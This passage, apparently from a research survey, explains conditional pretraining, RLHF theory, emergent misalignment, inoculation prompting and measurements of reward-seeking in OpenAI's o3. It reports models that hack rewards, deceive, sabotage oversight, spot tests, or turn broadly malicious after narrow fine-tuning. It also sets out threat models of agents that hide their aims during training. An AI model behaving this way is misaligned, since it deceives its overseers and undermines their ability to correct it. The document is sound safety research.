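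The same scorers that labelled the training text also graded the results, so the thirteenfold improvement shows that the model learned to write text that gets good scores from the classifier. People might have judged the improvement smaller.

### Early and late labels

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the tags could be left out until fine-tuning. They took models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining on untagged text and used tagged text for the rest. A model trained with tags throughout produced 1.3 detected items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 when tagging began halfway through and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth.

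InstructGPT then wrote prompts designed to draw out bad text over ten rounds, building each time on its most successful ones. On personal information, the model with tags throughout did as badly after ten rounds as a fine-tuned model did after one. But the tagged model's results worsened with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

In a forum post about the paper, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they suggested that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They called this the Fresh Start Hypothesis and said they lacked strong evidence for it. Part of the gap may have arisen because introducing new tags to a trained model disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

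The experiment compares labelling text early in training with labelling it late, so it does not show how labelling compares with RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because its results were not competitive with the other kinds of fine-tuning.

### The same target without maximizing reward

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfect predictor would learn to produce after a "good" tag:

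P(*x* given good) = P(*x*) × P(good given *x*) / P(good)

This has the same form as the optimum in the 2022 proof, which multiplies each text's original probability by exp(*r*(*x*)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If P(*x*) is the starting model's distribution, the two are identical whenever a text's chance of being tagged "good" is proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a program matched this optimum by keeping C every time, B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time. A labeller could instead keep every answer and tag each one "good" with those same probabilities. A network that learned to predict the answers tagged "good" would then behave exactly like a model perfectly tuned by reward with β at 1.

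As with a Decision Transformer, no step of this training favours high reward. After a "bad" tag, the loss falls when the network gives bad text a higher probability.

Korbak and colleagues assigned tags by a reward threshold rather than at random. If the threshold is a reward of 1, every B and C is tagged good and every A bad, so the model answers B 83% of the time and C 17%, the same five-to-one ratio as before. The model avoids A but doesn't shift from B toward C, which a reward maximizer would always choose. The forum post compares this to quantilization, a proposal for safer agents that pick at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the best one.

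A threshold also limits the damage from an enormous scoring error. If half of all segments are tagged good, the tag can at most double any segment's probability. The probability of the worthless string with a reward of ten million would rise from one in a million to two in a million. With a weak KL penalty, by contrast, a policy could write it once in a thousand answers. This limit on the damage assumes that the network predicts the labelled text accurately.

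Tagging each segment separately also gives up some control, but it creates less incentive for the model to plan ahead. Suppose a joke has two equally likely openings, both harmless, and one of them leads to an offensive punchline half the time. Both openings get a "good" tag, so the model still uses them equally often. Rewarding the whole joke for being harmless would favour the safer opening, because the reward would also depend on the punchline.

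The forum post argued for the hypothesis that conditional training exploits flaws in a reward model less than RLHF does. The 2022 proof weakens one version of this argument, since both methods can have the same target distribution. Any advantage has to come from less demanding targets, such as a threshold, or from how training approaches the target.

### Quark: repeating the cycle

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had already used reward labels to fine-tune GPT-2, but on text the model wrote. A program scores a pool of the model's outputs and sorts them into bins of equal size, each with its own tag. The model learns to predict the outputs in every bin given that bin's tag, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. It then writes new text under the tag for the best bin, the program adds this text to the pool, and the cycle repeats.

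In a test for offensive text, each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. At least one continuation was toxic for 52% of prompts with the original GPT-2, 4.4% with a model tuned with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, and 3.5% with Quark. These figures are based on automatic toxicity scores. People who compared Quark with PPO on the same kind of prompt picked each as less toxic equally often, but found Quark's text more fluent.

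The low-scoring text was useful. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the best bin, the toxic share fell to 1.4%, but the model's text became much less fluent and the proportion of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspected that the model had overfitted to a small set of high-scoring outputs.

Repeating the labelling and training brings the method closer to maximizing reward. If each round reproduced only the best fifth of the previous round's output, five rounds would leave the best 1 in 3,125 of what the original model wrote. Quark moves more slowly because it keeps old samples and has a KL penalty, but it has no fixed limit like the one set by a single round of labelling. Lu and colleagues call Quark a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update only trains the model to predict labelled text, but the loop around the updates searches for higher reward.

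### Tags and filters since 2025

Later researchers have tried labels on larger models, mainly for safety. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a warning tag through harmful passages while pretraining a model with 1.7 billion weights. The model predicts the label instead of receiving it. As the model writes, a search program compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model gives the warning tag the highest probability.

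They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after safety training and then a round of ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to wear safety training away:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
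| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags and the search program | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen the kind of request it was supposed to refuse. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, about 30% of requests succeeded, which they took as evidence for tagging early. But the 8% figure matches the full method's result, so the rewritten text may account for part of the difference.

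The best time to start safety measures depends on how people use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began the same measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting immediately worked best with the search program. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the measures began at 20% or 60%, and a model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe.

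Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filter used less than 1% of the training computation and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, but they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

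Plain descriptions can have some of the same effect as tags. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems behaving well in risky situations, about 1% of the training text. This cut the rate at which the base model chose the harmful option in multiple-choice scenarios from 45% to 9%. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut it only to 31%. The added documents covered the scenarios in this test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios they did not cover.

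### What labels cost

Conditional training teaches the model to write bad text when given the "bad" tag. Its operator can block that tag, and Lu and colleagues point out that developers could erase the tags for low-reward bins before releasing a model. But the behaviour remains in the weights, and ordinary text may be enough to trigger it.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable by Design* that a language model infers from its prompt what kind of source it is continuing, so whoever writes the prompt can influence that inference. Suppose the model starts at odds of 99 to 1 that the source is civil, and each rude sentence is 20 times as likely to come from a rude source. After two rude sentences, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the source is rude. In Korbak and colleagues' tests with hostile prompts, the "good" tag came before the attacker's text, which may be one reason the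 attacks kept improving.

Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the labels a separate input channel that the prompt cannot alter. Their model has about 3 billion weights and 844 labels for features of the upcoming text. When an attacker added text designed to cancel the chosen label, the label kept 92% of its effect. An instruction in the prompt kept 26% of its effect in one comparable model, 19% in another, and 85% in a model trained specifically to follow such instructions. Attacks that directly changed the model's internals could still remove most of the label's effect.

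Scoring errors are harder to fix because the model learns them as part of what "good" means. Korbak and colleagues' detector of personal information counted any name of a person, place or organization. A sentence about Napoleon at Waterloo could count as a leak, so a model trained on these labels would learn to avoid history as well as home addresses when asked for good text. Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the social biases of the service that scored toxicity.

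Labelling can also take a lot of computation. Korbak and colleagues expected it to take little compared with pretraining, since the scorer can be a small model, but Castillo and colleagues' much richer labels would take about half as much computation as pretraining if each document were used only once. Developers also have to choose the labels in advance, and adding one later can mean training again from the start, which is why Castillo and colleagues chose a broad set.

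### Why reinforcement learning stayed

In the forum post, Korbak and colleagues wrote that labelled pretraining would probably need more data than RLHF to produce an assistant like ChatGPT. They hoped it would reduce the amount of RLHF required, but did not expect it to replace RLHF.

The two methods need different data, which makes this plausible. A tag can only select behaviour that the model can learn from its training text, and in the early 2020s that text contained few examples of a helpful AI assistant. InstructGPT learned from answers that it and related models wrote, and needed rankings for only about 33,000 prompts. Its developers could also change what they rewarded without repeating pretraining.

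Some developers have combined the approaches. Korbak and colleagues note that Google tagged a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model and got good results on toxicity. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) goes further by adding preference training on a model's own outputs to pretraining, so even that stage now involves more than predicting a fixed body of text.

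## The hypothesis that fine-tuning conditions a predictor

A model trained on labelled text is a conditioned predictor by design. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked whether RLHF produces much the same thing. On their hypothesis, a tuned model is still a predictor, but it predicts as if given a further fact, such as that a very helpful assistant is writing. The rival hypothesis is that tuning turns the predictor into an agent with an aim of its own.

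The two hypotheses make different predictions about how real models behave in situations that training never covered. Korbak and colleagues' 2022 proof can't show which is right, because it describes only the answers an ideally tuned model would give.

### Conditioning on text

Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model as watching the world through a "camera", their word for the whole process that turns events into training text. A prompt gives the model the information that certain text exists, and a good predictor infers what sort of world would contain it. For example, if the text reports that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the predictor can infer that the treasure is probably already there. One of the researchers told a commenter that this was a way of thinking about predictors, and that real networks probably don't carry out such inferences literally.

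A prompt can establish only that a text exists, and the text may be false. When researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When the heading instead presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. The new heading made a confident author more likely without making the solution any more correct.

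### Two ways to lose the predictor

Hubinger and colleagues called their hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". If it holds, developers can choose a safe condition and design the reward to produce it. If tuning produces an agent instead, changing the condition does not ensure safety, since the agent may keep pursuing its own aim while hiding it.

They described two ways in which tuning could produce such an agent. A base model has to predict people, who plan, so it probably contains machinery for planning. Tuning for helpfulness might first make the model predict a helpful person or AI. Further training could then remove the parts of that prediction that don't affect the reward, until the planning machinery directly chooses what the network writes.

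The second way depends on training favouring networks with short descriptions. "Predict the next token" is a very simple aim for a network that already models the world well. "Predict what this particular kind of helpful assistant would write" may need a much longer description. An agent that has some simple aim of its own, and works out that it has to act helpfully during training, might need a shorter description than the assistant predictor.

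OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's fine-tuning to protect its test scores. Doing this should also make the first way less likely, because the network has to remain a general predictor. A KL penalty might help for the same reason, but neither method obviously prevents the second way.

### Rewards that fit more than one character

Even if fine-tuning always conditions a predictor, developers may not know what it conditions the predictor on. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that rewarding helpfulness could condition it on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the rewards.

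Suppose a base model, given the start of a conversation with an AI, assigns a 60% probability to the AI being unhelpful, 36% to it being helpful and 4% to it only pretending to be helpful. The last two give identical answers to every training prompt. Rewarding helpful answers rules out the unhelpful AI and raises the other two to 90% and 10%. The ratio between them is still nine to one, and more training on the same prompts will not change it.

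An agent that helps only to avoid having its aims trained away would give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training data alone can't distinguish it from either character. Tests in new situations can help, since a predictor should change its behaviour when the surrounding text implies a different author. But a pretender of either kind might recognize a test, which is why Hubinger and colleagues wanted tools for examining the network itself.

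### When the likeliest author is another AI

The danger that Hubinger and colleagues stressed most is that even a perfect predictor may imitate a hostile AI. A predictor asked for research beyond what people normally achieve may infer that an AI wrote it. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by a program in 2022. The predictor would then predict what that AI would write, and if the imagined AI is hostile, its research might be designed to manipulate the reader. This is risky even if the predictor is not superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

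Suppose a developer prompts the predictor for a complete solution to AI alignment, dated one year from now. The predictor assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to people producing one, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing that would plant a fake. If a solution appears, the odds are ten to one that the superintelligence wrote it.

The developer could add conditions that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories. But each added condition is improbable, and an existing superintelligence could fake the evidence for it. Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict an AI author, but a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Hubinger and colleagues also considered splitting the work into many modest requests. The developer could not safely feed the results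 of one request into the next, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing over a year.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" concluded that conditioning could safely yield human-level and slightly superhuman work, but nothing beyond the reach of any conceivable human society. It also argued that having a model predict the future is fairly safe if dangerous AI is unlikely in the real world, but dangerous if such AI is likely.

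Their main example of a model predicting an AI author is weak. A version of GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". But OpenAI had already tuned that model, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and when the researchers asked for the author at the start of the article, it answered "Sophia". The argument about chess does not depend on this example, and it now applies to some mathematical proofs too. Developers have gone against the advice to avoid predicting AIs by training every chatbot to write as one. The researchers who added stories of well-behaved AI to pretraining text accept this and try to improve the AI that the model predicts.

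### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence that tuning damages calibration. On part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was significantly worse.

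Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the same holds for free-text answers. They drew many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models were not. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reward is not the only possible cause of poor calibration.

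An exact Bayesian update on the reward could produce results like these, even though they seem to count against the conditioning hypothesis. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the first is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer 0.1 points higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, optimal tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by *e*⁵, or about 148. The tuned model gives the first answer a probability of 99.6%, though the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

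Poor calibration therefore means that a tuned model's probabilities no longer describe the world, but it doesn't show whether the model has become an agent. The loss of calibration also appears reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised training after reinforcement learning restored one model's calibration on seven tasks.

### Mode collapse and a mistaken cause

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus described a tuned version of GPT-3 whose answers had become strangely alike. Asked whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often giving each successive token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. The tuned model's rolls of a supposedly fair die were also heavily skewed.

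Janus also edited the model's answers partway through. The text that followed would fit the change for a sentence or so and then often return to almost the same ending. Sampling more randomly produced nonsense before it restored any variety. Janus thought this looked more like the behaviour of a coherent, goal-directed agent than of a simulator, and at first attributed it to RLHF.

The attribution was wrong because OpenAI had tuned the model on highly rated samples, without the reinforcement learning that janus had assumed. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply by another researcher at Conjecture, found that a successor trained with RLHF did not share the preference for 97. Across several prompts, neither kind of tuning consistently produced less varied numbers than the base model.

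Hubinger and colleagues regard training on highly rated samples as essentially the same as a reinforcement learning update, so the correction matters less than it might seem. A commenter on the reply objected that variety at each token is the wrong thing to measure. In Christiano's story about the over-trained model, the wording could vary a good deal, but the text always arrived at a wedding party. The commenter also found the RLHF model's poems far more alike than its predecessor's.

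Users also want some of this narrowing. Another commenter pointed out that if a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, a good assistant says "probably" every time, whereas a sampler says "yes" 80% of the time. Mode collapse is good evidence that tuned models stop sampling from plausible continuations. It is much weaker evidence that they resemble agents, since a fixation on the number 97 serves no evident goal.

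### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best evidence for the conditioning hypothesis is a surprising kind of generalization. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

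Two control experiments help explain it. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original explanation that providing flawed code on request doesn't imply malice. Under the conditioning hypothesis, an unrequested flaw is evidence that the author is malicious, and a malicious author would also give bad medical advice.

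*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a reward doesn't describe a malicious character, they suggested that training had drawn on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

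They then looked inside GPT-4o for features whose activity had increased after the harmful training. One, which they called the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a similar set of internal directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour. These directions existed before the harmful training, as the persona selection model would also predict.

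*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's existing alignment. This erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues got similarly strong effects from supervised training of a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

The effect depends heavily on context. Dubiński and colleagues compared ordinary questions with questions that contained some cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as computer code:

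| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on insecure code alone | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near zero | 7.1% |

A predictor that infers its author from context could behave this way. But the result in the last row doesn't fit the original explanation well, because under that explanation a request for flawed code should remove any sign of malice. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, so this result may depend on the model.

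### Permission to cheat

No developer would deliberately train a product to write insecure code, but reward hacking arises in ordinary training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack their rewards in the company's production reinforcement learning setup. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models became misaligned well beyond the tasks they had cheated on. RLHF safety training then removed the misbehaviour in tests resembling ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

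MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Misalignment was 75 to 90% lower in later tests, even though those tests left this permission out. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

Other researchers have found similar effects in supervised training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explicitly asked for code that passed only the supplied tests in the training prompts, and the models were then less likely to write such code when nobody asked. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing it when used in training. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on three harmful datasets while telling them "You are a malicious,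 evil assistant". This nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

These results are hard to explain if training only strengthens whatever earns reward. The model cheats with or without permission, and the grader rewards it either way. Permission changes what the cheating implies about the character who does it. An assistant that exploits a loophole against its user's wishes is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while one that has permission to exploit it is following instructions.

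Wang and colleagues' own experiment with reward hacking is a partial exception, which suggests that not every form of cheating implies the same character. Their models hacked real coding tasks without becoming broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the format of those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced this to nearly zero in tests without it. When the test included the instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model identify as Hitler again.

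A predictor that inferred its character from the meaning of a prompt would not respond this way to the opposite instruction. The model seems to have learned, at least in part, to react to familiar words.

Such triggers were weaker in conditions closer to Anthropic's. After training on deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt if another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if it had written them itself. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included written reasoning lowered its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These experiments used supervised training, so they don't settle how much of the improvement in Anthropic's reinforcement learning was real and how much was misalignment that a trigger could still bring out.

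### Accepting the hypothesis and rejecting the plan

Fine-tuning can act as evidence about a character even if the resulting model is no longer a pure predictor. The network might use what it learned about malicious people to become an agent with malicious aims, much like the takeover by planning machinery that Hubinger and colleagues feared. Their hypothesis is that training selects among characters the model can already produce, and that the resulting model only predicts. Emergent misalignment therefore supports the first claim better than the second.

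Some critics accept that fine-tuning may condition a predictor but reject conditioning as a safety plan. In an online discussion, one critic agreed that models might generalize "in a conditioning-ish sort of way" even after reinforcement learning, and that developers could adjust their training to exploit this. But the plan improves on RLHF only if developers understand exactly which condition they have imposed. A developer who keeps trying prompts until the output looks better is selecting for high scores without knowing why they are high, much as in reinforcement learning. A useful model's predictions probably also have to account for its being an AI, which makes it hard to limit the model to predicting people.

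The critic also objected that careful conditioning gets less out of a model than ordinary tuning, so developers would have to wait for a larger and more dangerous model to do the same work. A defender of the approach replied that larger models were coming anyway, and that researchers would need to study the risks of powerful predictors whatever people used them for.

The reply gives a good reason to study the risks, but it doesn't answer the point about knowing the condition. Dubiński and colleagues' results strengthen that point. The researchers chose the inoculation prompt and knew every example in the training data, but the opposite instruction still triggered the behaviour they had tried to prevent.

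## OpenAI's o3: what heavier reinforcement learning changed

The case against the reward-maximizer picture rested on models that learned most of what they knew by predicting text and then received light reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty. From late 2024, leading developers trained their models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, and some published recipes dropped the penalty.

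OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, provides the best evidence so far of what heavier reinforcement learning changed. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research reported that as o3's reinforcement learning went on, its behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded.

### Rewards that a program can check

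In RLHF, the reward comes from a network that predicts people's preferences, and that network's errors limit how far training can usefully go. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the network with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running code. In the standard form that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

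A confident tone or a string of nonsense rarely passes such a check. But somebody still has to write the check, and code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. The method also suits some subjects better than others. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the predecessor of o3, the greatest gains came where a program could verify the answers, according to SemiAnalysis' June 2025 report *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*.

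The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to one problem, and the training program calculates an advantage for each. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

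### Training without the penalty

Published recipes differ on whether to keep the model near its starting point. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) includes a KL penalty in the objective to keep the model from straying too far from a reference model. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) and *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) write the standard objective without one. These papers show that the penalty is no longer a fixed part of the method, but they don't reveal whether OpenAI used it for o3.

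Without a penalty for diverging from the base model, Korbak and colleagues' 2022 proof no longer applies. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a clear method nine times as often as by an obscure one. With a pass-or-fail reward and even a tiny penalty, the optimum is the base model conditioned on passing, so the tuned model keeps that ratio. With no penalty, every model that always passes earns the same reward, whichever method it uses. The base model then influences the result only because training starts from it.

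The algorithms still limit each update. With a typical setting, once an update has raised a token's probability by 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. But this limit is relative to the model just before the update, not the base model, so 20 updates could raise a probability from 1% to 38%. Without the penalty, the model can therefore move far from the base model, though it won't necessarily do so.

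### The share of compute

Tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Even in June 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories were generally using little compute for reinforcement learning, especially compared with pretraining. Seven months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the laboratories were focusing on increasing that compute and that it was producing major gains in capability.

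*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Since then, according to the paper, pretraining has grown little, and developers have turned to training existing models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

The most specific figure comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute for its coding model went to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That balance is very different from InstructGPT's, but the figure also includes training other than reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that the previous version was pretrained further on code-rich text before its reinforcement learning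 began. Cursor's model is also a poor guide to how OpenAI divided its compute for o3, because it is a specialized product built on another company's model.

Compute is an imperfect measure of how much a model learns from reward. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem learns only whether it succeeded, while pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text shows it the actual next token at every step. Reinforcement learning could therefore use most of the training compute and still provide a small part of the information.

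### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only draws out those the base model already had. The algorithm is one reason to think it draws them out. If all eight answers to a problem fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization* attempts to recover a training signal from such problems. Rush also reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved Composer 2's performance after reinforcement learning, as one would expect if reinforcement learning builds on what the model learned in pretraining.

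On the other hand, small successes can build on each other. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each one 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the hard one 81% of the time. In an example from SemiAnalysis, o3 could combine zooming in, reasoning and running calculations to work out where someone had taken a photograph, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it for that task. The earlier experiments with ciphers and chess puzzles also supported opposite conclusions.

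Part of the disagreement is over degree. A base model gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking, training only changes those probabilities. If the base model would find a solution once in 10,000 attempts, training it to write that solution every time takes a divergence of 9.2 nats from the base model, and it is reasonable to call that drawing out an ability. If the base model would find it once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, the divergence is 92 nats, and the ability is new for any practical purpose.

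Reinforcement learning may change what a model is trying to do just by drawing out what the model already knows. A base model was trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to teach it what a grader is, only that thinking about the grader leads to higher reward.

### Separating the grader from the developer

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3 had learned to seek reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring process in a test or a monitor that watches the model after release.

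A system that has only learned habits that score well isn't reward-seeking under this definition. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, for example, exploited a flaw in its reward without any notion of a grader. Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting, so a model might consider its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training and ignore it in ordinary conversation.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that serves its developer and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The can-seeking and counter-seeking robots were hard to distinguish for the same reason. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

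Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users. The researchers therefore instilled beliefs by fine-tuning the model to predict synthetic documents, as in pretraining. These documents, such as invented news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, described what someone rewarded or preferred. They never described how AI models behaved, because the model might have imitated that behavior.

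At first, each set of documents described the preferences of only one party. This failed because models assumed that other parties shared those preferences. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style.

Each later set therefore gave two parties opposite preferences. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Each party had about 4,600 documents, for a combined total of about 20 million tokens. The other parties were OpenAI's leadership and EU law, a comparison with little natural authority over a coding assistant. The other two style choices, how to write loops and how to handle errors, also have no correct answer.

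If *R* is the share of answers that use double quotes, the measure is:

gap = logit *R*(grader prefers double, users single) − logit *R*(grader prefers single, users double)

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If it uses double quotes in 90% of answers in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap is 2.20 − (−0.41), or about 2.6.

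Log-odds are useful for measuring changes in a feature that is already very common or very rare. A rise of eight percentage points from 46% to 54% adds 0.32 to the log-odds, while the same rise from 90% to 98% adds 1.69, because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to become more common.

### Checking the method on known cases

Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on three models whose loyalties they had chosen. They started from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and told it to act for the grader, the users or the leadership in situations where the three disagreed. They kept the runs in which it complied, rewrote its reasoning so that the loyalty seemed to be its own, and fine-tuned a model on the edited runs.

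On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three models. How often the grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops, differed by 81 percentage points depending on whether the grader or the users preferred them.

The measure worked less well for the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three coding tests. The researchers attribute this to weaker training of that model and to the original model already favouring the grader. This is plausible, since fine-tuning had moved the model towards users. The result suggests that a change in the gap between versions of one model is more reliable than the size of the gap in any one version.

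### Grader beliefs over o3's training

The researchers then took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the part of o3's reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. None had received safety training. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran the models on 14 coding tests.

The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had become more responsive to authority in general. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a test that involved a promise, but smaller and mixed on two other tests.

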